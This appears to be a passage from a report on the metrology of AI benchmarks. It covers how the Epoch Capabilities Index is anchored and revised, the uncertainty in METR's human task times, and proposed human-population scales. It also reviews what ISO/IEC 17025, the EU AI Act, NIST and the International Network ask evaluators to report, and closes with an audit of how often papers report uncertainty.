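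No such comparison includes models stronger than the strongest reference. In Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 on a scale of general capability, and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3. The reference laboratories could add stronger open-weight models as developers release them, which would narrow this gap but not close it.

Laboratories can therefore get a frozen model to meet the first three conditions with ordinary work, mainly by agreeing on the procedure and paying for the runs. They need new evidence of commutability for each generation of models. Until that evidence exists, they can use a frozen model to find faults but should be wary of using it to adjust scores.

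### How a capability scale links benchmarks

The scale in that comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

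Here $s_{mb}$ is the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ the model's capability and $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
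|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Solving the formula for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s_{mb}}{1 - s_{mb}}$$

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML and another that scores 72% on ARC-AGI both get about 150 on the index, even if they have no benchmark in common. They can be compared because other models have scores on both benchmarks, and those scores determine the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

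The formula also gives the GUM's sensitivity coefficient. An error of 3 points in a score near 50% changes the estimated capability by 1.5 on WeirdML and 0.6 on ARC-AGI. At 95% on ARC-AGI, the same error changes it by 3.0, because a nearly perfect score gives little information about the model's capability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, then estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

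Two organisations can use the same formula and still get scales that do not match. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page profiling the organisation, Anthropic runs an internal version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its values are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal data with Epoch AI's.

### The two models that fix the scale

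Benchmark results alone cannot determine the numbers on this scale. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Someone has to choose a zero and a unit, just as the freezing and boiling points of water once defined the Celsius scale.

Ho and colleagues used an old benchmark, WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI uses two anchor models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If $C_S$ and $C_G$ are their capabilities on any other version of the scale, then

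$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

On the WinoGrande scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81, GPT-5 at 2.65 and OpenAI's o1 at 2.28. The conversion puts o1 at 141.2.

According to Epoch AI's methodology, the two anchors have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. This is legitimate for a reference that defines a unit, such as the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram until 2019. But the anchors' benchmark results contain random errors like any others, and these errors carry over to the other models' scores. If GPT-5's results place it 1 point too high relative to the rest, GPT-5.5 Pro comes out 1.6 points too low, because it lies beyond GPT-5 on the scale. Epoch AI has not always treated the anchors as exact. Its table of models up to June 2026 gives GPT-5 an interval from 147.3 to 156.3.

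Uncertainty is largest far from the anchors. In the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the interval is 5 points wide for o3 (146.8), 18 points wide for the first GPT-4 (125.8) and 35 points wide for LLaMA-7B (91.4). The old models' intervals are wider partly because of this distance and partly because those models have fewer informative scores.

### Why past values change

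In that table o1 stands at 142.3, and in a later edition at 142.7, although o1 itself had not changed. Other models moved too, most of those below by more than o1:

| Model | Table up to December 2025 | Table up to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 150.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first edition and behind it in the second. These shifts are small compared with the intervals, so the two editions do not contradict each other. But a policy with a limit at 152.5 would have put the two models on opposite sides of it in December and swapped their positions in June.

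Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed, because each new result affects the joint estimate. Suppose an old model scored 60% on a benchmark with slope 0.1 and difficulty 138, which implies a capability of 142.1. If newer models then do worse on the benchmark than their other scores predict, the benchmark's estimated difficulty might rise to 139, and the old model's 60% would imply a capability of 143.1. New scores for the old models or changes in the statistical method could also explain part of the difference between the two tables.

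Metrologists name each edition of a revised scale, as with the International Temperature Scale of 1990. Epoch AI could likewise freeze the difficulties, slopes and their uncertainties in a yearly edition, and publish a conversion to the next one. A result such as "152.0 on the 2025 edition" would then keep its meaning after later revisions.

### Withdrawn anchors and revised benchmarks

The withdrawal of an anchor model is harder to remedy. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own platforms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5 from its API, the service through which other people's software uses its models. After both dates, most outsiders cannot run either anchor on a new benchmark. They can only compare a new model with a surviving model that was tested on some of the same benchmarks as the anchors,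 and then compare that surviving model with its successor. Each comparison adds uncertainty, as does each calibration in the chain down from the kilogram.

Access to a model does not always end on its developer's retirement date. Cloud companies that offer Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again. It acknowledges that, in the meantime, researchers lose access for comparative studies, even though the weights still exist.

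A model's name alone also doesn't fully identify an anchor. In the table up to December 2025, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 4.1 points above the June 2024 version, which is the anchor. In a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI representative said the upper anchor was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the December table lists GPT-5 at high effort at 150. Epoch AI initially intended to keep the anchor values fixed as it added benchmarks, but says it may revisit them.

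Benchmarks change as well. After FrontierMath was corrected, Epoch AI kept the old and new versions in the index as separate benchmarks. It rescales scores on the old version to account for the problems known to be faulty, which make up 43% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of Tier 4. A score of 30% on the old Tiers 1 to 3 becomes 30/0.57 = 53%. This assumes that no model got credit on a faulty problem. If a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the new one.

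Anchoring the scale on benchmarks would avoid depending on models that can be withdrawn, because anyone can keep a set of questions indefinitely. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, fits its capability scale to ten anchor benchmarks first and then adds the others. But later models may be trained on those questions, so the paper refits its scale with a new set of anchors to check for contamination.

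The other option is to use open-weight anchors, which any laboratory with enough computing power could run on a new benchmark. DeepSeek-V2, at about 125 on the index, and GLM-5.2, at about 153, span a slightly wider range than the present pair. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, these anchors would look stronger on well-known benchmarks than on new ones, which would shift the scores of models placed relative to them.

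### Can one number stand for every model?

The formula gives each model a single capability, so it predicts that a stronger model does better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues know this is false and chose it for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern.

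This is a failure of commutability. A Claude model evaluated mostly on coding benchmarks gets a higher value than it would from mostly visual ones, and no choice of anchors prevents this. The size of the problem varies. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the typical gap between a predicted and an actual score corresponds to about 11 points for a model scoring near 50%.

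Item response theory assumes that the errors remaining after accounting for ability are random and independent. Jo and Wilson object more generally that current AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because wording, settings and context shift their results in one direction. A benchmark usually gives each question only one wording, so the effect of that wording does not average out and becomes part of the estimated capability.

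Broad conclusions drawn from the index seem to survive these problems, so it looks suitable for tracking general progress over years. *Frontier Lag*, which used it to measure how far academic studies trail the best models, found effects in the same direction when it repeated two of its tests with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. To support a claim that one model is 2 points better than another, Epoch AI's index would also need a reference that laboratories can test on new benchmarks, and evidence that the two models respond to the benchmarks alike. Open-weight anchors and fixed editions would provide much of what the reference requires. The evidence requires separate scales for separate skills, which Epoch AI has begun to publish for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security.

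### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon appears to have a physical unit, which the index lacks. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The SI second is defined through the caesium atom, and any stopwatch is accurate enough to time the tasks.

METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of many lengths. In simplified form,

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

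where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ the model's horizon and $\beta$ how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate $p$ is 50% when $t$ equals $h$. If every $t$ in the set is 30% too long, the horizon also comes out 30% too long, and nothing in the model's results reveals the error.

The weakest step is therefore assigning a human time to a task. The measurand is how long skilled people need, but a stopwatch measures only how long one person took on one day. In an invented example, three engineers finish a task in 6, 9 and 14 hours. Their geometric mean, the usual average for quantities that vary by factors, is 9.1 hours. The scatter gives it a relative standard uncertainty of about 25%, far larger than any error in the clock. The engineers also have to represent a defined group, and others might dispute who counts as skilled, whether they should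 already know the code and whether they may use AI tools.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. An estimate can be a sound Type B evaluation. If the estimator judges that the true time lies within a factor of two in either direction, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the relative standard uncertainty is about 40%. Averaging over 26 tasks would reduce this to about 8% if the errors were independent. But if the estimators generally overestimate how long experts take, the error is common to all 26 tasks and averaging does not reduce it. The strongest models are the most affected, because the long tasks determine their horizons.

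This step is not a calibration in the sense used for a balance, because there is no better standard to compare the engineers' times with. The clock's traceability chain is complete, but it establishes only how long a particular attempt took.

The statistical model matters too. In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and a correction to its modelling lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, enough to reduce a five-hour horizon to four hours. The error had nothing to do with the definition of the second, and timing people more accurately would not have revealed it.

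Ho and colleagues tried to use human time to give their capability scale a concrete meaning. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which METR had horizons and tested it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. Their formula,

$$h = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}\ \text{minutes}$$

puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and GPT-5 at about 3 hours. This supports the idea that both scales reflect something common, but it cannot correct the human times, because the fit adopts any error in them. METR's horizons have also since become one of the benchmarks in the index, so agreement between the two is now partly built in.

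Further work could supply much of the missing link. Having three people attempt each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take at least 624 hours, and more if some attempts failed. A second organisation could then time its own experts on a sample of the same tasks to show how much the choice of people matters. With a written definition of "skilled" and an uncertainty on each task's time, human time could become a procedure-defined quantity with a documented reference. The procedure would need repeating as tasks get longer, and three attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work would take three person-months.

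### Scales based on the world's population

A human baseline is the score people get on the same benchmark, and evaluators often use it to claim that a model has reached or passed human level. The claim depends on which people took the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that many baselines come from graduate students, collaborators or online workers who were easy to recruit. It cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples, different test items for people and models, and results without uncertainties.

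A larger sample would solve only part of this problem. If 12 experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average estimates the mean score of similar experts with a standard uncertainty of 2.9 points. If all 12 work in the same department, that figure does not include how they differ from experts elsewhere. The baseline is also of little use once evaluators replace the benchmark with a harder one.

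Romero and colleagues propose a scale that would outlast individual benchmarks. They want to express the difficulty of an item as the share of the world's population that would get it right. If that share is $p^W$, the item's level is

$$L = -\log_B p^W$$

With $B = 10$, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. The meaning of a model's level on a skill would then not depend on any other model. Romero and colleagues see this as an advantage over scales fitted to a population of AI models, because that population changes quickly.

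They build the scale from items in public tests such as PISA, the international survey of school pupils, for which the success rates of the people tested are known. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each item demands of 18 skills and kinds of knowledge. It then predicts how many people in the world would succeed, based on the test-takers' success rate and descriptions of the test-takers and the world's population. It has to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. These predictions determine a separate base $B$ for each skill.

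The language model's prediction is the step that lacks calibration. Romero and colleagues tested it by having the model extrapolate from subgroups of test-takers to the full sample, and they report low errors for the best method. This is useful evidence, but the full sample of a school survey resembles its subgroups much more than it resembles all of humanity. The tests and some of their results are also public, so they may have been in the model's training data.

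Small errors in the prediction become large ones at the top of the scale. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of people would solve a typical level-2 item. Then $B = 5$, because $5^{-2} = 0.04$, and one person in 3,125 would solve a typical level-5 item. If the true share at level 2 is 9%, $B$ is 3.3 and the level-5 figure is one person in about 410.

At the lower levels, researchers could replace the prediction by testing a random sample of people in many countries. This would be expensive, and they would have to repeat it as populations and schooling change, but the method is well established. At the upper levels, no realistic sample is large enough. With $B = 10$, an average of 0.1 people in a sample of 10,000 would succeed at level 5. The strongest models already outscore experts on many tests, so the part of the scale that matters most for them would have to be extrapolated.

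Even a perfect human scale might not be commutable, because different things can be hard for people and for AI models. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that human and model errors are correlated given a good measure of difficulty, and METR's results show that models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. But Jo and Wilson list failures that are rare in people, such as getting a question right but then wrong when someone rewords it. For each skill, evaluators would need to check that a model's success rate falls steadily as the level rises. If a model solves 70% of level-4 items and 50% of level-2 items, its results do not define a position on the scale, however accurately someone has measured the human population.

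## What do standards, regulators and laboratories ask evaluators to report?

Laboratories that test drinking water or steel usually follow ISO/IEC 17025 (current edition 2017), the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires them to evaluate measurement uncertainty and establish metrological traceability. AI evaluators follow looser, mostly voluntary rules that focus on valid and reproducible results.

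### The standard for testing laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is voluntary, but a laboratory must meet it to become accredited, and many customers and regulators require accreditation. Clause 7.6 requires the laboratory to identify the contributions to measurement uncertainty and account for all the significant ones, including those from sampling. If the test method rules out a rigorous evaluation, a testing laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from "theoretical principles or practical experience".

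The evaluator in the worked budget could not test other servers and scaffolds, so they followed this clause by setting limits of ±2 points based on published comparisons.

According to a note to the clause, a laboratory satisfies the requirement by following a well-recognised test method, provided the method limits the main sources of uncertainty and prescribes how to present the results. Benchmark developers could therefore do much of the work once for everyone who runs their benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 already sets resource limits, but its developers would also need similar limits for the scaffold, the grader and the service that runs the model.

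The standard requires a laboratory to state the uncertainty in a test report only when it matters for the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects conformity to a limit. The last condition would apply to a score of 45.5% against a threshold of 50%.

For traceability, clause 6.5 requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations to "an appropriate reference", which is the SI where technically possible. Otherwise, the laboratory can use certified reference materials, or reference procedures, specified methods and consensus standards that are clearly described, accepted as fit for their intended use and supported by suitable comparisons.

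An AI evaluator can describe a procedure clearly without help, but acceptance and comparison depend on other people. For example, ARC Prize describes its Standard harness well, but OpenAI disputed whether the official procedure tested GPT-5.6 Sol fairly.

### EU law and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding but requires little on uncertainty. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once these duties apply, the provider must state in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not require the provider to state the uncertainty of that level. Suppose a provider tests a system on 100 cases and declares an accuracy of 94%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from 87.5% to 97.2%, but a buyer who sees only the 94% cannot know this range. Technical standards written to support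 the Act may require more.

Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This paragraph places no duty on developers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

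A result is internally valid if it is right for the conditions of the test and does not come from a fault in the method, such as a wrong answer key. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same procedure.

A developer could address each of the three requirements with a number from an uncertainty budget. External validity, for example, depends partly on the choice of items, and reproducibility depends partly on the servers and the randomness of the output. But the requirements do not prescribe a budget, so a developer can also argue in prose that it meets them. Reproducible results are also not necessarily traceable, because laboratories can reproduce an error that they share.

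### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guide's practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging.

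Princeton University urged NIST to cover reliability as well as capability in the final version of its draft. NIST does not appear to have published that version, and the International Network still referred to the draft in July. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

NIST has also issued drafts on other kinds of evaluation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the August draft of NIST AI 200-2 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on generic tests. A hospital could then test whether a system will work on its own wards, but its results would be harder to compare with another hospital's because their tailored tests measure different things.

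NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft from 24 November on uplift, the extra help that a model gives a person with a task. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February. An uplift study typically compares people who have access to a model with people who do not, so its uncertainty budget needs a row for the choice of participants as well as one for the tasks.

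The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, where a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations emerged, according to NIST (2026). In July 2026, the Network published voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests.

The Network asks evaluators to report results with "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. But it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope and does not specify which measurand the interval should refer to. In the earlier 198-item example, an evaluator could report an uncertainty of either 1.4 points for those items or 2.8 points for similar items and still follow the guidance.

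Several of the Network's other recommendations would help evaluators build an uncertainty budget. The Network recommends running several trials per item, using a power analysis to choose the number of items, and checking an LLM grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends recording the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. The guidance does not include an instruction to combine these sources into one uncertainty.

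The guidance includes traceability in a weaker sense. The Network recommends version numbers for evaluations so that evaluators can trace each result to the exact version that produced it. This is like recording a balance's serial number. A traceability chain needs such records, but they do not show how the balance's readings relate to a known weight.

A different recommendation comes closer to calibration. Because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, the Network advises evaluators to check that their results on a small exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones. But it suggests using only 2 to 5 items. For a model that should score 80%, a result on five items has a standard uncertainty of 18 percentage points, so the check can detect only large faults. The published score may also come from a different prompt or scaffold, and often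 has no stated uncertainty. With more items, an agreed procedure and a certified value, this check would be the frozen-model comparison.

### What the metrology institutes are doing

National metrology institutes do two easily confused kinds of work on AI. In one, AI is part of the measuring instrument, as with the heart-rhythm models covered by Bilson and colleagues' framework. The other measures the AI model itself, as a benchmark does.

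The methods overlap, since both need probabilities for classifications and a way to combine sources of error. But a cardiologist's verified recordings, which can serve as a reference for a heart-rhythm model, can't be used to calibrate a score for mathematical skill.

The National Physical Laboratory now has a Centre for AI Measurement, with a contract worth £10.5 million from April 2026 to March 2030. A European metrology research call also covers the uncertainties of AI. Either could help with benchmark scores if it funds work that treats the AI model as the thing being measured, such as reference procedures and comparisons between laboratories.

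NIST has started to test AI models directly. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme from July 2026 in which NIST runs models on data that developers cannot see or use for training. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same metrics. Organisations that contribute a dataset receive NIST's measurements of leading models on it.

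The programme gives participants a common procedure and reduces contamination. It does not automatically make another laboratory's score traceable, because that laboratory cannot calibrate its own set-up against hidden questions. An organisation that contributes a dataset knows its own questions, so it could run the same models on them and compare its scores with NIST's. A gap would point to a fault in one of the two set-ups, as Anthropic's gap with the Terminal-Bench leaderboard did. To correct its scores, the organisation would also need an uncertainty for NIST's figures and evidence that the gap is similar for different models.

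NIST also works with companies on individual benchmarks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the renamed centre that wrote the AI 800-2 draft. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. If the questions are treated as a random sample of similar questions, that figure has a standard uncertainty of 1.9 percentage points, excluding any uncertainty from grading or prompts.

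The models' ratings of the severity of the potential for misuse also differed significantly from experts' ratings. This comparison uses the judgement of particular experts as its reference, so its uncertainty budget would need a row for the choice of experts.

### What published papers report

Anand measured how far research papers follow even the basic advice. Five search queries, fixed in advance, returned 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320 of them, and a language model successfully coded 312. Of these, 227 used an LLM grader to compare AI systems. The model had to quote the passage that supported each answer or record that the paper did not state it. The results for the 227 papers were:

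| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the grader model | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any uncertainty (interval, standard deviation or test) | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the grader | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |

A second language model coded the sample again, and a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated answers. The two models agreed only moderately on whether papers mentioned repetition. The person agreed closely with the first model, finding a mention in 5 of the 30 papers (16.7%), compared with the model's 6 (20.0%). Even these low figures may be too high, because the coding also counted repeated calls made only to switch the order of the answers.

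The share of papers that report any uncertainty is less clear. Anand gives it as 46% to 67%. The higher figure probably comes from the human coding, since 20 of 30 papers would be 67%. With 30 papers, the 95% interval is about 49% to 81%, so the larger automated sample gives the more precise figure, provided the model did not miss many statements of uncertainty.

Both figures are well above the 16.0% in the review by Bean and colleagues. This is not evidence of improvement over time, because that review covered articles that introduce benchmarks, while Anand's covers papers that use LLM graders to compare systems.

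An error bar can also be too narrow if it comes from resampling only the items, because it then ignores differences between graders. Anand found that the half-width of such an interval was 0.34 to 0.49 points on the 0-to-5 scale, while the smallest difference that one grader could reliably detect was 0.58 to 1.24 points. These figures include the deliberately weak grader and the old one, so the gap should be smaller for a panel of current models.

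The order of answers is a problem for papers that report win rates. Anand recovered 53 claimed improvements in win rate, and their median of 7.0 percentage points is smaller than the 8.6-point advantage that the first answer had in the separate experiment on answer order. The 15.9% in the table understates the share of these papers that controlled for order, because its denominator also includes papers that score one answer at a time and have no order to control.

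About 64% of the 227 papers report both the grader and the number of items, the minimum needed to estimate the smallest difference a paper could have detected. Anand compared 60 claimed improvements with the detection limit for MT-Bench and found that 40% exceeded it in papers that gave both details, against 24% in the rest. With only 35 claims in one group and 25 in the other, this 16-point difference has a standard uncertainty of 12 points and could easily be due to chance, though Anand takes it as a sign that better reporting goes with more robust results.

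The audit did not cover the reports that AI companies and testing organisations publish about new models, which vary in how much detail they give about results. METR gave intervals for two of its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, whereas OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement gave Astra's 99.9% without naming the scaffold next to the score. Even METR's time horizon is not traceable as ISO/IEC 17025 uses the term, because the human times it is based on have no agreed reference.
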